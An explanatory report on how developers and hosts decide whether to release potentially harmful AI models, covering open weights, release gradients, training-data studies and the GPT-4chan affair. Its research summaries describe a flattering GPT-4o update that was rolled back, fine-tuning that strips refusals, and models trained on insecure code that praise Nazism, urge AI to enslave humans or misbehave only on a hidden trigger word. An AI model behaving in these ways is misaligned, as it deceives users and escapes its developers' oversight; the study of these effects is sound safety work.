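# Self-regulation in releasing potentially harmful AI models: norms, precedents and gaps

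## What it means to release a model, and who can hold one back

A developer releases an AI model by letting outsiders use it, study it or take a copy. Some models can do serious harm if misused, yet few laws settle whether developers may release them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a survey for a Brussels think tank, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should make an advanced model public. The decision therefore falls mostly to whoever trained the model, the website that hosts it and anyone who passes copies on. Self-regulation means the rules they set for themselves and enforce without being legally required to.

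### Weights and interfaces

A chatbot or an image generator runs on a large file of numbers called weights. In training, a developer feeds the program text or images, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of making a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

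Altering an existing model costs much less than training a new one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals unintentionally.

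Most leading American developers do not release their models' weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how these companies run the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A chat website provides access through a text box. In both cases, the customer never receives the weights. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts their use. People often call such models "open source", though most come without the training code and data needed to rebuild them.

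A company that runs the model itself can check who its customers are, filter their requests, keep logs, close accounts and replace the model with a corrected version. This is called structured access, because people use the model through an interface that the developer controls and can shut off. None of these controls apply to someone running a downloaded copy. Developers can release a filter with the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), anyone who has the model can trivially disable such tools.

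There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model properly, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt the model to their needs.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI rolled it back. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a central repository for open models, and OpenAI has no way to roll back those copies.

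Deleting a released model quickly does not help much. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

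Anthropic ran Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its customers, so it could withdraw them after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Users had lost Fable, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access was back.

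The contrast is only partial. Removing a model from a website still puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even if a determined person finds a copy elsewhere. Switching off a hosted model does not remove the text or pictures that people have already made with it. A thief or a careless employee can also make a closed model public against its owner's wishes.

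A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again afterwards, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues count among the defining features of the subject. Holding back for a month preserves both options, which favours caution when the evidence is unclear. But the delay hurts the researchers and small firms who would have used the model.

### The gradient of release

Public argument tends to treat models as either open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with six levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. (Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which paid for the research and has a stake in open release.)

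| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | Stop before the next step | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | A website or app to type into | Filter, log, withdraw | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Filter, log, limit the number of requests, withdraw | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
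| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Offer corrections, try to enforce a licence | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Offer corrections | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit the system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over the risks. Keeping systems closed concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build them, a drawback Solaiman weighs against the gain in safety.

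Staged release fits awkwardly in the table because it describes a timetable, which a developer can apply to an API or to a set of downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it out of a similar, more recent table, which has seven levels and separates APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that do not. Gating can also apply at more than one level. A developer can require people to identify themselves, accept terms or win approval before they get access to a website, an API or a download. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the file to a friend, but still worth having as a barrier.

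*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary on the release gradient at the point where weights become public. A developer can return to more restricted access from any level before that point, but not after it.

A model's release level also doesn't determine how many people use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up to the gradient, separates release from access, which depends as well on whether people have the resources to run a system and find it usable and useful. Someone with an ordinary laptop can't run a very large open-weight model but can open a free chatbot in seconds. The need for powerful hardware limits the danger from the largest models less than it might seem to. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any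 skill.

### What, to whom, when and how

In May 2022, a year before Solaiman's paper, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, divided the release decision into four questions. The paper had a narrower subject, the access developers give to outside researchers, and is best known for proposing a review board, but its questions apply to any release.

The first question is what to release, and the assets fall into two kinds. Direct assets give access to a model that already exists. The developer may run a test on a researcher's behalf, open an API or hand over the weights. Indirect assets give others the means to build a model, such as a paper describing the method, the training code, the training data or computing power. Publishing a paper is therefore a form of release. A well-funded group could reproduce the model from a sufficiently detailed paper,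 but in practice papers rarely suffice, and builders also need the code, data and computers.

Liang and colleagues set out *to whom* a model should be released in stages, starting with trusted colleagues, then people who apply through a public call and are approved, then everyone. Access should widen only *when* some time has passed for analysis and the model has met a safety standard. As for *how* to release a model, they want developers to maintain it afterwards as programmers maintain software, with a way for users to report faults and for the developer to tell them about changes.

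In a hypothetical example of this scheme, a university group wants to build a filter that recognises harassment. It fine-tunes an open-weight language model on two million posts from an abusive internet forum. Such posts are toxic data, meaning training material with a large share of hateful, abusive or illegal content. The new model, here called Bramble, imitates the forum fluently.

Suppose the group keeps Bramble on its own server and runs tests that colleagues at other universities send in. The asset is direct and the ring is the innermost one. The group can begin at once because it sees every request. Bramble is close to fully closed on Solaiman's gradient. If a test looks like an attempt to produce abuse for actual use, the group declines to run it.

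The group could also combine structured access with gating by opening an API after three months of testing and admitting researchers who apply with a project. If the group sees in its logs that an account is writing insults to a named person, it can close the account, but it can't undo the insults already sent.

The group could also upload the weights, the two million posts and the training script for anyone to download, which would put Bramble at or near the fully open end of the release spectrum. It could later post a corrected version, but users could choose not to install it, and deleting the page would not stop the copies already downloaded from running.

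Between these positions, the group could make the mistake of withholding the weights, feeling it had acted responsibly, and publishing the posts and the script for the sake of science. Liang and colleagues were thinking of very large models, which are hard to copy because of the computing power required. Bramble was fine-tuned from a public model, so anyone with modest equipment could use the posts and the script to repeat that step and get something close to Bramble, perhaps something better if a stronger open-weight model had come out in the meantime. For models of this kind, the dataset can matter as much as the weights.

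### The parties in the chain

Bramble involves several parties. The *base-model developer* is the organisation that made the model Bramble is based on. The *creator* is the university group that fine-tuned that model. A *host* is a platform that stores models uploaded by others and offers them for download or use, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which is known for image models. A *distributor* is anyone who passes the model on after its first publication, by copying it to another site, repackaging it or selling access. The *user* types the request. One organisation can fill several roles, as Anthropic does when it trains a model and also runs it for customers.

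Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) describes a similar chain, but lists companies that build models into their products separately. Partnership on AI argues that several parties should share the work of reducing risk. It considers the usual focus on the organisation that trained the original model a mistake, since those who adapt and host models can also prevent harm.

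Base-model developers, creators, hosts and distributors each control only their own part of a release. The developer and the creator can decline to publish a model. A host can refuse an upload or take it down, and a distributor can respect that decision or bypass it by sharing the model elsewhere. After payment companies pressured Civitai into banning models that imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People had used the models to make sexual images without their subjects' consent. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to determine who should be held accountable for harm.

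### Scruples, norms, platform rules, pledges and laws

A member of the Bramble group who refuses to upload the weights because it feels wrong is acting on a personal scruple. That scruple becomes a shared norm when other researchers expect the same of one another. A platform rule is a condition that a host sets for using its site. A company pledge is a public promise about how the company will test or restrict its own models. These four make up self-regulation, which differs from law because a law binds people whether or not they agreed to it.

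| Kind of rule | Who can enforce it | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal scruple | The person who holds it | A bad conscience |
| Shared norm | Colleagues, reviewers, employers | Criticism, a rejected paper, lost standing |
| Platform rule | The host | Removal of the model, loss of the account |
| Company pledge | The company's own management | Embarrassment, perhaps lost customers |
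| Law | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders to withdraw, sometimes prosecution |

Norms depend on agreement, and agreement about releasing models is patchy. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language technology researchers thought that professionals should bear responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released. Platform rules carry a definite penalty but apply only on the platform, as the Civitai models showed.

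A safety pledge depends on the company that made it. Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025, it gave no public assessment of them against its own safety framework, and the framework did not require one. A pledge also does not bind competitors. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered it only through interfaces. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was giving away the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks did not measure the weapons risk.

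Licences combine self-regulation with law. The developer writes the terms and a court can enforce them, but the developer has to find the offender and pay for the case. Offenders are hard to find when people can download a model, because nobody can watch what they do with it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Few laws are aimed at release itself so far. In the United States, a federal agency's 2024 report advised against restricting open weights but kept the option for later, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026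 senators were still negotiating a power to block unsafe models. Vagle says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the First Amendment would protect from some kinds of licensing.

The June order against Anthropic, issued under existing export controls, shows that a legal order can succeed where requests fail. Axios reported that officials had spent hours that day asking the company to withdraw Fable, without success. Anthropic complied once the order arrived by letter, though it objected publicly to the decision. But the order could take effect in an evening only because Anthropic still had the only working copies. If it had published the weights at the launch on 9 June, every downloaded copy would have kept working after the company cut off its own customers three days later. Khawam argues that export controls can still have some effect on open-weight models if governments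 apply them at the right chokepoints, since the developer is no longer in control.

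## What makes a model harmful: its training data, its behaviour or its purpose

Scruples, norms, platform rules, pledges and laws all need a way to identify the models they apply to. "Harmful" is a poor criterion because people use the word for at least four different properties. A creator may have trained the model on toxic data. The model may produce harmful output, such as threats or dangerous advice, even in response to innocent requests. Someone may have built or advertised it for a harmful use. Or it may be capable of helping with a dangerous task, such as making a weapon.

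Bramble, the invented model from the previous section, has two of the four features that can make a model harmful: toxic training data and abusive output. It lacks the other two, since its creators meant it to help detect harassment and it would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Four properties that come apart

Suppose the Bramble group finishes the harassment filter it set out to build. The filter learned from the same abusive posts, but it outputs only a label, "abusive" or "not abusive". It has toxic training data but none of the other three properties.

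A swindler could rename a small, well-behaved open-weight model and sell it as a tool for writing scam letters, and the sales pitch would be the only harmful thing about it. Purpose is just as hard to infer from the training data of image models that imitate real people, like those that Civitai banned. Creators can train them on ordinary photographs, and the same photographs could be used for parody or for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without that person's consent.

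General-purpose models can have dangerous capabilities even when nobody built them for harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) collects warnings from developers that year. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within months, be able to give novices serious help in causing harm. Both companies sell these systems for everyday work.

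A model can also produce harmful output without toxic training data, a harmful purpose or any special skill. Researchers discovered this by accident when they trained a chatbot to write faulty computer code, an experiment described below.

### Imagen and the LAION datasets

Training data is an appealing criterion because a creator can check it before training the model. In May 2022, Google declined to release the code or a public demo of Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, partly because of its training data. Google's researchers had trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images from internal collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset that a German non-profit had gathered from the web. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) cites an outside audit that found pornography, racist slurs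 and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M. This finding contributed to the researchers' assessment that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

The training data was only one of the Imagen team's reasons for withholding the model. The team also worried that people would use image generators for harassment and misinformation. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and followed Western gender stereotypes when it depicted professions. It also drew people less well than other subjects. Human raters preferred its pictures to real ones 39.2% of the time, and 43.6% of the time when the team excluded images with people in them. The team treated the toxic data as a reason to suspect Imagen's behaviour, but it also had some direct evidence of that behaviour.

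Outsiders could audit LAION-400M only because LAION had published it, and nobody outside Google could audit Google's 460 million internal images. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Imagen with BASIC, another image model, whose developers used what was then the largest image-text dataset ever assembled. The 47-page BASIC paper did not address model safety or dataset audits. A companion study, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reproduces a template that Google used, in the researchers' phrase, to "(non)declare" its training data.

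Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has yet given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked. A norm against releasing models with toxic training data would therefore put the most pressure on developers who let others inspect their data.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's larger successor dataset, LAION-5B, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION distributes web addresses and captions, not pictures, so anyone who downloaded the full set of images would have fetched any abuse images that were still online. LAION took its datasets down and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 links removed. It could not clean the models that others had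 already trained on the data, including the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Old books, new models

Historical texts can be toxic training data without being illegal. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne are building Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text written before a fixed date. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot set aside knowledge of the war that followed, and neither can a chatbot trained on modern text. A model trained on nothing later than 1913 lacks that hindsight, but it has absorbed the prejudices of its sources. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project's GitHub page, the models will reproduce racism and misogyny. The team considers this useful because scholars want to study how people at the time expressed such views.

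The team announced a "responsible access framework" for the models. SourcePulse describes it as limiting access to researchers to prevent misuse. daily.dev, summarising the same project, reports that the team will publish its training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), with the framework covering sensitive content. These plans are hard to reconcile, because the team cannot publish the weights for everyone and also reserve them for researchers. Neither account specifies who would count as a researcher, who would decide, or what would happen to someone who passed the weights on. The team was still inviting suggestions about access by email. By about May 2026, five months after it created the page, it had released no models or data.

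Other groups with similar data simply published.

| Model | Training text | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| histLM (2021) | 19th-century English | Several small models | Weights public under an open licence |
| Ranke-4B | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion parameters | Planned for researchers; nothing public by about May 2026 |
| talkie (April 2026) | English up to the end of 1930 | 13 billion parameters | Weights public under an open licence |
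| TypewriterLM (June 2026) | English from 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion parameters | Weights and training data public |

(Parameters are the individual weights, so the count is a rough measure of a model's size.)

Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues (2021) released the models described in *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* on a public research archive, under a licence that requires little more than attribution. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) devoted two sentences to possible harm, explaining that their model reflects the culture and values of its texts and can therefore produce output that offends users. Both versions of talkie carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026).

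TypewriterLM is the closest comparison with Ranke-4B because both have a 1913 cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) built it from 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. They released everything, including the data, but warned that the model might generate content now considered offensive. They also promised safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases, because more capable historical models might pose risks to society.

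The training data does not explain why one team planned restrictions and the others did not. Some versions of Ranke-4B include text from the Nazi era, which might justify more care, but the restrictions as summarised also cover the 1913 version. No team reported a measurement of harmful behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on school science, common sense, following instructions and recall of historical events. The better of its two chat versions correctly explained and dated only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so dangerous capability is not the concern here. But neither they nor Levine and colleagues, who built talkie, reported how often their models produce slurs unprompted. The teams based their release decisions on untested assumptions about how old books affect a model, which may be wrong.

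### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the assumption by training small language models, each with about a billion parameters, from scratch on different mixtures of text. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added posts from 4chan, the anonymous forum that also supplied the data for the notorious GPT-4chan, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points, to reduce the role of chance.

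To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two standard test sets and had an automatic rating service score the replies from 0 to 100. Without any correction, models with more 4chan text in their training data generally produced more toxic output. The researchers then tried three ways to reduce it. The first was a written instruction to be respectful. The second was preference training, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers. The third was steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal signals away from toxicity while it generates text.

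| Treatment | Toxicity score, clean data | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

These scores come from ToxiGen, a test set whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The ordering was the same on the other test set. Every treatment worked better on the model trained on 4chan data. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the scores with steering rose again but stayed below those of the clean model.

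Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A language model represents each concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and steering the model away from one concept disturbs others. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as the largest value of |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*, where each v is a vector of length one in a concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept dropped sharply as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, training a model on plenty of toxic text should make it possible to steer the model away from toxicity with less effect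 on other concepts. Results from larger models were consistent with this explanation. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal signals slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

Steering at full strength noticeably worsened the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, more than it did the clean model's. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced this ability very little, and still did better on ToxiGen than strong steering of the clean model.

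A release decision depends heavily on who applies the correction. A company that runs the model on its own servers can steer every reply. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the steering off, and would then have a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. Preference training changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. Training on the same 4chan posts could therefore make a model safer if it is hosted but less safe if its weights are released. The paper does not test this or describe any release of the trained models.

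The result also comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and 10% is the best share of toxic data only for that model size and amount of training data. The researchers advise others to find their own figure by experiment. Still, the result is enough to refute a rule that any model trained on toxic data is toxic.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Training data matters much more when the concern is dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of an open-weight model by never training on it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge, such as questions about how viruses carry genes into cells.

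Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

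The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions where they had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within several hundred steps.

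A user can get around the filter by pasting a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, which the model can then use to answer. When the researchers combined this with fine-tuning, none of the defences they tested worked. They concede that 10,000 training steps take little computing, and that anyone able to run 100 can probably run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good material to train on. The documents and test questions the researchers used had cost their makers more than $200,000.

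Li's team had found that toxic data could make a model easier to correct, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that removing dangerous data made models safer. To explain the apparent conflict, O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, trained without toxic and generally harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them cannot easily reconstruct it, but a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results, and it means that a developer cannot count on a data filter to prevent abusive output just because filtering works for biology.

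The team published its code and let anyone download its models, both filtered and unfiltered, reasoning that the models were weaker than open-weight models already available. As a precaution, it withheld the dataset of filtered training text. Researchers already had to apply on Hugging Face for access to the biology documents behind the blocklist.

### Harmful behaviour from data without hate

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) accidentally produced a broadly misaligned model by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises, as they report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In each exercise, a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. Someone screening the dataset for hate speech would have had no reason to reject it.

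The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But when the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some replies included praise for Nazi ideology, illegal advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. A second model graded the answers to eight such questions and marked 20% as misaligned, meaning contrary to what people would want from the system. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

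The researchers ran several controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The content of the code alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the intent implied by the exchange matters, because giving flawed code to someone who trusts you is a kind of betrayal.

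Fine-tuning on number sequences had a similar effect. Researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the sequences. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had a format close to the training data. A later study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, removed 34 such numbers, leaving a dataset in which a human reader would see nothing objectionable, and still found that training on a misaligned model's sequences could pass on the misalignment.

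Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict whether a model could cause harm in practice. They also report another group's finding that the effect needed at least 75% of the coding examples to be insecure, and that a little further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably. So a creator who mixes a few insecure examples into a large dataset is unlikely to produce a harmful model by mistake.

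The team put its datasets on GitHub. It had no GPT-4o weights to publish because it had fine-tuned that model through OpenAI, which keeps the weights. It also trained open-weight Qwen models, and the article's data statement lists the datasets but no weights for these models. Anyone with the 6,000 exercises and a suitable open-weight model can repeat the fine-tuning.

### What a release norm can use

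Toxic training data is a poor general test of whether a model is harmful. The test would have blocked the release of a harassment filter and every historical model in the table, but allowed the insecure-code model. It also depends on developers disclosing their training data, which they can refuse to do.

Two narrower rules about training data are justified. Creators should not train on images of child sexual abuse, because collecting and copying them is a crime and a further wrong to the child, regardless of how the model behaves. Developers who can remove detailed technical knowledge of weapons from the data before training have good reason to do so, and to keep the removed documents private. Other toxic data is a reason to test a model more carefully before release.

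A model's purpose is a useful criterion when its creator states it openly. A host does not need to test a model advertised for making fake nude images of strangers before removing it. But the creator can upload it again with a blander description, and a creator's good intentions do not restrict what other people do with a model they download. Even if the Bramble group is sincere, a harasser could still use its model to automate abuse.

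Behaviour and capability are better criteria because they directly affect what a model could do to people, and a creator can measure both before deciding whether to release it. The test has to match the form of release. For a model behind an interface, it makes sense to test the whole system, including its filters and steering. For downloadable weights, the creator should test the model without them, and again after cheap fine-tuning of the kind a stranger might try. Li's 4chan model would do very well on the first test but worse than its clean counterpart on the second.

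Much of this testing is affordable. Li's team used a few thousand prompts and an automatic scoring service, which a university group could manage. Tests of dangerous capability are expensive to design, but small creators can reuse public ones, as O'Brien's team did. A model that passes may still be harmful. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the request, and a tester who does not know the word would probably miss the misbehaviour.

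A norm also has to set limits, and these should be different for abusive output and dangerous capabilities. Scholars may need a model that reproduces the racism of 1913, so a high score for offensive output could be a reason to restrict access to the model rather than withhold it. Access restrictions are too unreliable for a downloadable model that could help someone make a weapon.

The historical models would be an easy place to start. TypewriterLM's creators could measure how often it makes racist claims without being asked to, and the Zurich team could run the same prompts on Ranke-4B before deciding who may have access to it.

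## GPT-4chan: what was done, who objected and what the host decided

It was clear without testing that GPT-4chan produced abusive output. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, called it "the most horrible model on the internet" when he released it in June 2022. He had trained it on posts from a hateful forum, used it to post there without telling the forum's users, and then put the weights online. Few people objected to the training, but hundreds condemned the undisclosed posting. Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, changed its decision about them twice within days.

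### Training on /pol/

The "politically incorrect" section of 4chan, /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism and misogyny. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published a dataset of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from more than 3.3 million threads, dating from June 2016 to November 2019. They wanted to help researchers study the forum, and they let anyone download the data.

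Kilcher used these posts to fine-tune GPT-J, EleutherAI's open-weight language model. The project took roughly three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (The Gradient, 2022). Nobody could ban him from using GPT-J, because anyone could download the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface, where it could monitor what customers did. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, argued that OpenAI would have banned Kilcher for trying this with GPT-3 (cited in Vee, *Automated Trolling*, 2022).

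Cramer also tried Kilcher's public demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. Posting as KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, she reported that three of the four results were offensive. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

### Thirty thousand undisclosed posts

Before releasing anything, Kilcher connected the model to /pol/. He used a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, so that the posts seemed to come from the Seychelles. Many users took about two days to realise that something was wrong, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic as you'd expect*. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Mellor (2022) explains in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the bot's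 frequent blank posts gave it away. It had learned from users who posted a picture without text, but it could not post pictures.

Kilcher then ran nine more bots for 24 hours. They made about 15,000 posts, or one per bot every 52 seconds. Kilcher said this was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Altogether the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts, none of them identified as written by a program. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

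### What Kilcher released and what he kept back

On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment. Kurenkov reports that Kilcher also released a website where anyone could try the model, code for running it on a server, benchmark results, and the weights on Hugging Face. Kilcher warned in the model card, a page that documents how a model works and what it is for, that the model would very likely produce hate speech, and he strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits on scope, impact and duration.

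Kilcher did not release the code for the bots, and he offered the logs of their conversations with 4chan users only to researchers who contacted him. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could have handled the weights the same way. Requiring an email request is a crude form of gating, but it needs no special platform feature, and Kilcher was already using it for the logs, which were less dangerous than the weights.

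### The TruthfulQA result

Kilcher's main scientific argument for the model was its score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice version. Kilcher said in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

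Kurenkov gives a more mundane explanation. All three models did worse than random guessing on this version of the test because they had learned popular misconceptions from the web and chose them over the right answers. Suppose that each question has four options. Random guessing would score 25%, while a model that favours popular myths might score 20%. If fine-tuning on unrelated text erases some of those myths, the model's answers become more random and its score rises towards 25%, even though it has learned nothing true. Kurenkov argues that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have produced an even better score.

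GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. This part of the test counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers, and Kurenkov suspects that 4chan-style replies were too unlike its training examples for it to grade them reliably.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. To make *Yotsuba*, a successor to GPT-4chan, frzr-labs trained a newer base model, Qwen 2.5, on a cleaned version of the same posts. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54, which frzr-labs attributes to conspiracy theories and satire in the data. But both results would also be expected if training on 4chan mainly makes a model's answers more random, which would raise a very poor score and lower a good one.

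Kilcher told critics that he had meant to expose a flaw in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Kurenkov could find no place where he had presented the result that way, although Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark's shortcomings, and Vee considers the criticism a legitimate contribution to research. Even if Vee is right, Kilcher could have made the point by publishing the scores. He told Vice that he posted the model so that others could reproduce his results. That is a reason to give it to people who run benchmarks, and they could have asked him for it.

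### Hugging Face's conditions, gate and block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was working on a gating feature, but it was not ready. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that if Kilcher had asked about the 4chan bots, the company would probably have tried to discourage him. So Kilcher seems to have discussed the upload with the company beforehand, but not the bots.

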